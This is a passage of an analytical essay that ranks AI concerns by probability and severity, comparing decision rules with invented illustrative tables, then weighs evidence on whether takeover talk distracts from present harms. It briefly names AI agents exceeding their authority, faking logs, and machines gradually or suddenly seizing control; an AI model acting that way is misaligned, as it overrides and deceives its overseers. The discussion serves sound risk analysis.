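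The mean may still be the right number to act on, even though Bates is right that it hides how many people expect almost no danger. If a ranker considers each of the five people equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the mean, 2.5%. The median better describes what a typical member of the group believes. A reader needs both, along with the five original figures, so that someone with good reason to distrust the person who said 10% can remove that answer and calculate the mean of the other four, which is about 0.65%.

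## Combining probability with severity to produce a ranking

Ranking the concerns requires weighing severity as well as probability, because the most likely harms are often the smallest. People who compare risks mostly use one of four rules. They multiply probability by severity, take precautions against every serious and credible threat, ignore anything below a set probability, or put the worst possible outcome first. The order of the five concerns depends on the rule used.

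### Multiplying the two figures

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a harm has a yearly probability of 0.9 and would kill 1,000 people, its expected harm is 900 deaths a year. A scenario that would kill all 8 billion people has an expected harm of 80,000 deaths a year if its yearly probability is one in 100,000, and 80 million if it is one in 100. The two harms rank equally when the scenario's yearly probability is 900 divided by 8 billion, or about one in 9 million.

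Ranking by expected harm counts every death equally and works well over many decisions. If a government faces thousands of separate hazards and has accurate probabilities, it will almost certainly lose fewer people in the long run by always reducing expected harm as far as it can than by following another rule. This long-run argument is weaker for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because there are no later cases to average it with.

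Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above one in 9 million a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% comes to about one in 1,000 a year, and the superforecasters' figures for his premises come to about one in 24,000. Multiplying these probabilities by billions of victims ranks a machine takeover well above a harm that kills 1,000 people nearly every year. Such estimates can be unstable, and Carlsmith's own varied by a factor of ten with his mood. To reject the ranking, however, a critic has to explain why small and unstable probabilities should get less weight than the formula gives them.

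### Price on how low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responded to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100 launches.

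Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. It is close to the one in 9 million at which the two harms above tie, but only by coincidence, and the units differ. Price's rate is per flight, so anyone who applies it to AI has to decide what corresponds to a flight. It could be one new model, one training run, or a year of AI use worldwide.

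Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. An emergency room accepts that many people it treats as possible heart attack patients will turn out to be fine, because sending the wrong one home could be fatal. Courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price infers that setting aside an existential risk requires a much higher standard of proof than taking it seriously.

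That is convincing as a rule for deciding what to look into, but the bar should rise with the cost of the response. A response is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the fraction of the risk that the response removes, and *C* the cost. Suppose that $10 million spent elsewhere would save one life, and that a response removes a thousandth of the risk to 8 billion people. A study that costs $1 million is then worthwhile if the probability is above one in 80 million. A ban that costs $1 trillion and removes the same thousandth is worthwhile only if the probability is above one in 80. A person could therefore support the study and oppose the ban without contradiction.

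### Precautions against credible threats

Under the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Part of the principle's appeal comes from past failures to act in time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof of the link to lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

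*New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009) separates weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A European conference on the seas adopted a strong version in 1994, under which even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

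The strong version of the precautionary principle leads to contradictions because precautions have risks too. A ban on research into powerful AI might prevent a takeover, but it might also delay a program that would have detected the next pandemic early. Someone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both the research and the ban.

In 2006 John Weckert and James Moor tried to resolve the contradiction by ranking duties. They held that the duty not to cause harm is generally stronger than the duty to do good. They placed the duty to prevent harm that one's own past conduct may cause between the two. On this view, a company should hold back an unsafe agent, because releasing it would harm people, while withholding it would only fail to help them.

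Clarke objects that the same kind of duty often applies on both sides. Suppose a hospital has replaced its triage nurses with a program that might fail. The hospital would be responsible for any deaths that resulted from keeping the program running, but also for any that resulted from switching it off, because it dismissed the nurses. Clarke also denies that the stronger kind of duty always takes priority. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, it seems right to knock him out with a rock to save everyone nearby, even though that harms him.

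Weckert and Moor also limited their principle to credible threats, which stops an invented disaster from triggering precautions. Roache objected that a principle meant to be *more* cautious than cost-benefit analysis would then ignore some risks that cost-benefit analysis counts. For example, cost-benefit analysis would count a one-in-100,000 chance of everyone dying as 80,000 expected deaths, but the principle would ignore that risk if the scenario was judged not credible.

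Whether Roache's objection succeeds depends on what "credible" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the principle by David Resnik that requires scientific arguments for a threat, such as a precedent or an analogy with something known. Resnik adds that we may accept a threat as plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen. For example, a large asteroid impact is credible but extremely unlikely in any given year. If "credible" means "supported by good reasons", the principle still covers most of the unlikely threats that Roache worried it would exclude. Her objection works against people who take the word to mean "fairly likely".

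Even with that clarification, the principle only identifies which threats deserve precautions. Someone still has to rank them by judging how serious and how reversible each one is.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which people treat a risk as zero. Everyone ignores some small risks. Hardly anyone, for example, considers falling meteorites when planning a walk. People have limited attention and estimate tiny probabilities badly, so a threshold saves them from examining many improbable disasters.

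It is hard to choose a probability below which a harm can be ignored, because nothing in the world changes at round numbers such as one in 1,000 or one in a million. The result also depends on the unit of time. A takeover with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 is below a threshold of one in 5,000, but over fifty years its probability is about one in 200. Splitting up a risk can also put it below the threshold. Someone could dismiss a takeover through the power grid, another through the banks and another through the army because each is too unlikely on its own.

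Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should decide. In their view, anyone who applies one will either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or need more information and computing power than ordinary people have. If a machine is certain to kill one of 10 million people at random, someone who checks each person's risk separately finds only a one in 10 million chance each time, and so could ignore a sure death. Adding up the risks first would avoid this mistake, but it requires estimating every tiny risk, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

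In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) defends the idea of a negligible risk by using a measure based, roughly, on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how probable it is. A particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but its winning would not be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. This doesn't help much with AI, because the two camps disagree about whether a takeover would be an abnormal result of building very capable machines or the normal one.

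The risk researchers Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle more modestly, as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). If a threshold is only a way to save effort, it should be low enough that the ignored harm matters less than the effort saved. For a scenario that would kill everyone, even a threshold of one in 9 million a year could mean ignoring an expected 900 deaths a year.

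### Putting the worst outcome first

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the estimates, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6.

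Clarke repeats a similar example from the economist John Harsanyi. Someone in New York has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that starts the next day. The plane to Chicago might crash, so a person following maximin would take the bad job.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- The decision makers have no reliable probabilities.
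- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.
- The outcomes are realistic.

A machine takeover arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people who want advanced AI often hope it will cure diseases and end poverty, and they care a great deal about those gains. Clarke makes the same point about genetically modified crops, whose supporters hope for secure food supplies worldwide. He also notes that Gardiner admits to making little progress in separating realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

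Maximin and another cautious rule, minimising regret, can lead to opposite choices. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have been. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody is sure why. Adding a chemical might save the lake but would do 5 units of harm to the animals that drink from it, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. If the chemical doesn't work, the total loss is 17, so a follower of maximin leaves the lake alone. Someone minimising regret adds the chemical, because that can cause a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing can cause a regret of 7 if the chemical would have saved the lake.

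Maximin also fails when a foundation uses it to choose among grants. A grant might make a takeover less likely but could hardly rule it out, so the worst outcome would be the same whichever project got the money. To get a ranking, the foundation has to change the rule and order the concerns by the worst thing each could lead to.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how multiplication can go wrong when the probabilities are tiny. An unarmed mugger tells Pascal that he has magic powers and will give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the promise has an expected value of 100 happy days. The money in his wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands the wallet over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

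One answer is that a promise should become less believable as it grows. Pascal reasons like this earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger raises the offer from 100 livres to 20,000. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Another answer is that some other magical being might reward Pascal equally for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works only if there is no more evidence for one than for the other.

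Price thinks the mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. He is right about the total risk. One in 10,000 a year is of the same order as an American's chance of dying in a road accident, which people wear seat belts to reduce. But the chance that one small donation prevents a takeover may be far less than one in a billion, even if the total risk is large. Balfour (2021) builds a new mugging on this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, without any appeal to magic. The argument requires only plausible claims about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

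Some philosophers accept conclusions of this sort. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than a certain modest gain if the possible gain is large enough. In his example, $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future.

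Wilkinson answers the objection that choosing the research seems absurd by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, which is a foolish way to treat a risk of that size.

Wilkinson also argues by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the probability by another millionth of its value seems better still if the number of lives again rises enormously. After about 16 million such steps, the probability is below one in 9 million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny cut in the probability. He grants that some readers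 will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

He also considers the objection that each of us lives only once and makes too few decisions for the wins from such gambles to outweigh the losses. He answers that many people make moral decisions, so the wins could outweigh the losses across all of them. This is less reassuring when the gamble concerns the survival of humanity, because we have only one planet, and winning other gambles can't make up for losing everyone on it.

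One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count. But ranking an expected 900 deaths above a one-in-10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths would require a limit below 9 million deaths. The loss of everyone alive would then count as no worse than the loss of a city the size of London. Few people would accept such a limit, so disputes about extremely small probabilities matter less for ranking AI risks than they first appear to.

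The instability of the estimates is a better reason for doubt, but it affects low estimates too. Suppose a critic's argument puts the yearly chance of a takeover at one in a billion, but the critic allows one chance in 1,000 that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the critic would put the yearly chance at one in 1,000. The overall yearly chance is then about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the critic's original figure and well above the point where the two harms tie.

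This reasoning can also be misused, since someone could say of any fantasy that we can't be sure enough to ignore it. The calculation depends on the critic's fallback figure of one in 1,000, which also needs justification. For a scenario with no path from present conditions, the figure should be tiny. People are rightly more than 99.99999% sure of many things, such as that their next ticket in a big national lottery won't win the jackpot.

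### Whether future generations count

The calculations so far count only people alive today. Suppose extinction also counts as a loss to everyone who would have been born later. With another 800 billion people over the next several thousand years, an invented number, the probability at which extinction ranks equal to 900 deaths falls from one in 9 million to about one in 900 million.

Many people reject that step because they don't think someone who never exists has lost anything. Others accept it in principle but point out that nobody knows how many future people there would be. The choice matters most for people who give extinction a very low probability. Someone who puts it at one in 1,000 a year would rank extinction first either way.

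If machines subjugated humanity, later generations would exist and would live under the machines' rule, so even someone who thinks that extinction does no wrong to the unborn has a reason to count them. However, a world run by machines would have different couples and different children, so the people born into it could not have had free lives instead, though they could still complain if their lives were bad.

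Any rule for counting harm to future people should apply to every concern. A loan-scoring program that keeps families in one district poor for several generations also harms people who are not yet born.

### Scoring subjugation without deaths

Machine rule that kills nobody scores zero in a count of deaths. One remedy is to borrow from health economics, where researchers count a year lived with a disability as a fraction of a healthy year lost. Let *w* be the fraction of a life's value that a person loses by living under machine rule. If all 8 billion people spend the rest of their lives that way, the loss equals 800 million deaths if *w* is 0.1 and 4 billion if *w* is 0.5.

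To choose a value for *w*, one can ask people what risk of death they would accept to avoid that life. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk has a *w* of 0.1. The answers would vary widely. Some people have faced much greater dangers to escape or overthrow dictatorships, while many others have lived under dictators and considered their lives well worth living. For Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but no longer direct anything, a person who cares only about welfare might set *w* at zero.

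The method has two weaknesses. People's answers could change once they had grown used to machine rule. The method also adds up individual losses, but a country's people hold the power to change its laws collectively, so asking them one at a time may miss part of what they would lose. Still, readers can dispute an explicit *w* of 0.1 more easily than a table of deaths that omits the loss altogether.

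### The five concerns under each rule

The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. Harm is measured in deaths or their equivalent, with $10 million of damage counting as one death. *w* is 0.1 for (d) and 0.5 for (e), on the assumption that a sudden seizure would be harsher than a gradual loss. The probability for (d) is the chance that the loss becomes irreversible in a given year. The figures exclude future generations.

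| Concern | Yearly probability | Harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An agent exceeds its authority | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| (b) A weapon or vehicle kills by misclassification | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| (c) Nobody is answerable for a machine's decision | 0.9 | 200 | 180 |
| (d) People gradually lose control | 1 in 1,000 | 800 million | 800,000 |
| (e) A system suddenly seizes control | 1 in 10,000 | 4 billion | 400,000 |

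The worst-outcome rule needs different figures, because the worst case is much worse than the usual one. The illustration uses a winter blackout that kills 10,000 people for (a), an attack on the wrong target that starts a war and kills 10 million for (b), and a scheme that wrongly cuts off medical care and kills 5,000 for (c). The figures for (d) and (e) stay the same. These are the resulting ranks:

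| Concern | Expected harm | Precaution against credible threats | Threshold of 1 in 5,000 a year | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Exceeding authority | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (b) Misclassification | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (c) Nobody answerable | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| (d) Gradual loss of control | 1 | 2 (early steps only) | 1 | 2 |
| (e) Sudden seizure | 2 | On hold | Dropped | 1 |

The precautionary column relies most on judgement. It follows the earlier screening, which set aside a lasting seizure of a power grid for now and treated only the first steps of (d) as plausible. Those steps, such as a ministry becoming unable to work without its software, are less severe than the end of the process. They rank below deaths on the road or near a target, but above wrong decisions that an official could still reverse. A person who found all of (d) and (e) credible would move (e) to first place and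 (d) to second.

### Changing the figures

The ranking is useful only if it holds under reasonable changes to the guesses behind it. The next table shows the order by expected harm when each input is changed on its own.

| Change | New order |
|---|---|
| None | d, e, b, c, a |
| (b) does 100 times as much harm | d, e, b, c, a |
| (e) has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 | e, d, b, c, a |
| (e) has a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million | d, b, e, c, a |
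| Gradual loss of control counts as no loss (*w* = 0) | e, b, c, a, d |
| (a) does $20 billion of damage, not $1 billion | d, e, a, b, c |
| No harm counts for more than 1 million deaths | d, b, c, e, a |

Most changes to the estimates would leave (d) and (e) ranked above the others. For (e) to rank below (b), its yearly probability would have to drop from one in 10,000 to less than one in 4.4 million. For (d) to do so, its yearly probability would have to drop from one in 1,000 to less than one in 890,000. The estimates of Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by a much smaller factor.

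The order of (d) and (e) is much less certain. Their scores differ by a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, so it would be more accurate to call them tied. The order of the three present harms is also uncertain. Concern (a) overtakes (b) if rogue agents do about as much damage in a year as all the cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Better records could settle the order of (a) and (b) within a few years, but no comparable records will settle the order of (d) and (e).

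Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking without any new evidence. At a threshold of one in a million, the ranking is the same as for expected harm. At one in 5,000, concern (e) drops out, and at one in 500, (d) drops out too, leaving (b) in first place. A reader given a threshold-based ranking should therefore ask for the rankings at thresholds ten times higher and ten times lower.

The worst-outcome ranking depends on how bad an outcome someone can imagine. If a machine mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack, and the resulting war kills 5 billion people, then (b), the concern that usually represents present harm, would replace (e) at the top of the list for the same reason that a takeover normally ranks first.

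### Why lost responsibility resists scoring

The 200 beside (c) covers only what a forecaster could measure, such as lost income and the hardship that follows. It leaves out the fact that nobody answers for the decision, which is why the concern has its own row. Suppose two people wrongly lose the same benefit for the same three months. An official apologises to one and explains the mistake, while the other learns only that the system produced the result and that nobody is responsible. Both have lost the same amount of money, but most people would say the second has suffered a further wrong.

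The wrong of making a decision that nobody answers for is hard to measure. Asking people what they would pay for an explanation mostly reveals how much money they have. It is also unclear how to add such wrongs together, or whether a thousand unanswered complaints about $10 are worse than one about a prison sentence. If analysts did agree on a price, an agency could pay it and keep making decisions the same way, so people would get compensation instead of the accountability they asked for.

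A lack of accountability has some measurable effects. When nobody is answerable for an error, nobody has much reason to correct it, so it lasts longer and affects more people. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years while its victims complained. A ranker can estimate how many extra months an error lasts and add the harm from those months to that error's row in the ranking.

A minimum requirement works better than a score for the loss of accountability. A legislature could insist that every refusal of a benefit have a named official who can explain and reverse it, whatever rank the concern gets. The concern's row in the table needs a note that the score leaves out this loss, so that nobody mistakes a low score for a finding that the loss is small.

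## Dividing attention between present harms and future ones

A ranking of concerns doesn't settle how much work each one should get. The concern at the top may already have thousands of people working on it, or nobody may know how to reduce it, while one further down may be cheap to reduce and have almost no one trying. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, therefore judge a problem by three things: its size, its tractability (how much of it extra work would remove) and its neglectedness (how little work it gets now). Written as fractions, the three multiply to give the good that one more dollar does:

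good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem removed) × (share removed ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The fractions stand for size, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $1 million doubles a $1 million budget but adds only 0.2% to a $500 million budget, so the last fraction is much larger for a neglected problem.

The expected harms in the next table come from the earlier illustrative ranking, and the other figures are also invented. Sudden seizure appears twice because people disagree so much about whether anyone can reduce the risk of it.

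| Concern | Expected deaths per year | Spent now per year | Share removed by doubling the spending | Deaths prevented per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Misclassification | 900 | $500 million | 5% | 0.09 |
| (c) Nobody answerable | 180 | $5 million | 10% | 3.6 |
| (e) Sudden seizure, if tractable | 400,000 | $200 million | 1% | 20 |
| (e) Sudden seizure, if barely tractable | 400,000 | $200 million | 0.01% | 0.2 |

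Misclassification does five times as much harm as unanswerable decisions, but an extra $1 million does 40 times as much good when spent on unanswerable decisions. Preventing sudden seizure would be a better use of the money than either if doubling the spending on it would remove more than 0.18% of the risk. Nobody knows whether it would, and this uncertainty affects the division of money more than most of the arguments about probability do.

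The last column gives averages over a whole doubling, and returns usually fall as the best projects get funded. A foundation should therefore fund the top row only until the next dollar would do more good in another row. Skills are harder to move than money. A lawyer who is good at benefit appeals may be of little use in a laboratory that tests AI agents.

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to misjudge. A problem may have few people working on it because nothing useful can be done, or because it isn't real. Estimates of neglectedness also depend on what counts as work on the problem. If carmakers' own testing counts as work on (b), the $500 million might become $5 billion, and an extra $1 million would look a tenth as useful.

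### The distraction claim

Some critics say that talk of machine takeover has already drawn effort away from helping people whom AI is harming now. The best-known statement of this view is the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price answered with his argument for a low bar. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the risks are.

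Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the charge more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want regulators to deal with harms that include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". One of their examples is the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

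*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* quotes the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who wrote that existing harmful systems are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". This is not enough to rank the harms, because a real harm is certain but not necessarily large. The argument is more convincing as a warning about neglect. A man arrested because software matched his face to the wrong photograph needs help this week, and he is easy to overlook when people are worried about the end of the world. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) likewise says that misinformation and privacy hazards "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation".

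These writers are mostly concerned with institutions. Suppose a regulator has 20 staff, who spend the spring drafting rules for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. They can't spend the same months investigating a program that screens tenants, and the companies they regulate may well prefer it that way, because rules for imaginary products cost nothing to obey. The claim has three parts, each of which someone could test:

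1. Attention is limited, so that work on one harm leaves less for others.
2. Talk of takeover uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms become worse, or last longer, as a result.

Nordmann assumed the first part when he called ethical concern scarce. It is clearly true of one official in one afternoon, but less clearly true of a whole country over ten years, since a new worry can bring in new money and people. Judging the other two parts requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had talked about takeover.

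### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

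Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* risks, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would have looked significant by chance, and they corrected for this.

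| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in rated impact in the second study supports the distraction claim, and the larger third study did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study's results are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. Every group in that study, including the one that had just read about existential threats, also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

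This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about biased algorithms or lost jobs, but weak evidence about the regulator with 20 staff. Participants gave separate ratings, so they could worry more about everything at once, while an agency that hires a specialist in runaway AI may have to do without a specialist in housing. Reading five headlines once also differs from hearing the same warning for three years. The participants weren't dividing a budget, drafting a law or choosing a research topic.

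*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is right to count the result against a simple story about distracted individuals and to treat funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the same experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

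### Evidence from laws and money

Bills are a better measure of institutional attention. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills introduced in 42 American states in 2025 that could affect private companies' use or development of AI. By its classification, about 30% of them dealt with high-risk automated decisions, employment or health, and about 8% with "AI safety" or frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Talk of takeover does not appear to dominate AI legislation in the states.

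A defender of the distraction claim can point out that bills are easy to introduce, and only about 9% of the 210 became law. In 2025, no state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk decisions like the one Colorado had passed the year before, while California and New York enacted laws on frontier models. But Gluck and colleagues attribute the difficulty of passing broad laws mainly to industry and free-market groups, who warned that such laws would stifle innovation. Those groups would have opposed the laws even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Companies may still accept frontier laws as the cheaper option, as Hanna and Bender would expect, but showing this would take evidence from the negotiations.

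Present harms continued to get attention in 2026. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm's review of the period up to May, describes states passing laws on automated decisions, companion chatbots and deepfakes. Washington now requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*). Laws on frontier AI also advanced. The Illinois legislature approved a bill that would require yearly outside audits, which Duball and White call the first requirement of its kind (*Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*). When the White House moved to override state AI laws, its executive order exempted child safety protections, which address a present harm (JD Supra, *AI Chatbot Regulation*).

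The British government held a summit in 2023 that emphasised existential risk, but the House of Lords later called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning and argues that even a focus on immediate harms can miss what happens in poorer countries, such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya before language models existed. A count of American bills can't show this kind of neglect.

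The evidence about money is thinner. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that policy attention and funding are going to forms of governance that nobody can design until the feared system exists. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received more than $600 million, an enormous sum for an advocacy group. But most of it came from one gift of cryptocurrency, and a donor who cares about extinction might otherwise have given nothing to people who study biased algorithms. To show that money was diverted, a study would need to find more funders who cut their grants for present harms when they began to pay for work on takeover than funders who increased both.

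### Swoboda and colleagues' test of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues state the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

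Swoboda and colleagues find that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues see limited evidence that companies steer the debate, and mention that Google's chief executive publicly called his company's biased image generator unacceptable and took it offline. Politicians have passed laws on deepfakes, and California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

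They conclude that the claims are largely unsupported. This is fair to the argument as they reconstruct it, but some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. The veto shows that one governor was not carried away, but legislators had already spent much of a session on the bill. They also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, and continued funding for organisations that work on it, but interest might have grown faster without the distraction of takeover fears. A lack of evidence that takeover talk causes hype also doesn't rule out that it does. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so its examples should be checked independently.

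In their most useful passage, they concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, because particular measures do compete. For example, a developer worried about present harm might remove racist material from the training data, which someone worried about takeover might consider useless for preventing it. So the distraction claim is probably false of public opinion, unproven for legislatures and foundations, and sometimes true of a single team choosing what to work on next.

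### The opposite worry

People who fear a takeover sometimes make the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms leaves no room to prepare for one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compare waiting until the danger is visible to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. They argue that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them. They also reject the idea that attention is scarce and say that AI safety is not an either-or issue. But if they are right about scarcity, neither present harms nor takeover fears can crowd out work on the other.

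The point about time holds even without the claim about crowding out. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objects that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were plainly urgent. But urgency depends on both when the harm would arrive and how long preparation takes. A government can reasonably wait if a harm is 20 years away and the defence takes 5 years to build, but it is already late if the harm is 10 years away and the defence takes 15.

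A common reason for waiting is that people will get several chances to stop, which Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. Before a machine could do without people, someone would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the economy that maintains it, and perhaps give it weapons. Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Some checkpoints are easy to see, such as connecting a program to missiles, but there is no such checkpoint when a ministry slowly stops training people who could do its work. Even where a checkpoint exists, someone must have decided beforehand what would count as a reason to stop, and that preparation requires very little now.

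Campaigners may also shift towards present harms because it is hard to engage the public with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction campaigns have failed to produce lasting public engagement, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This counts against the fear that talk of takeover captures the public's attention. It could also worry someone like Yampolskiy, because a movement that recruits people over chatbots and jobs may end up with members who want rules about those issues rather than about extinction.

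### Measures that serve both

Some measures reduce present harms and also make a loss of control less likely, so people can support them even if they disagree about takeover. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and suggests that refocusing on present concerns would counter the long-term risks. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that every AI catastrophe requires some human failing, such as carelessness or greed, and that fixing these failings to reduce present harms would leave little need for separate work on takeover. They reply that identifying the failings that matter may require studying takeover scenarios. Training a company's staff to spot biased outputs, for example, does not teach them to notice an agent that fakes its logs.

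Three measures are good candidates:

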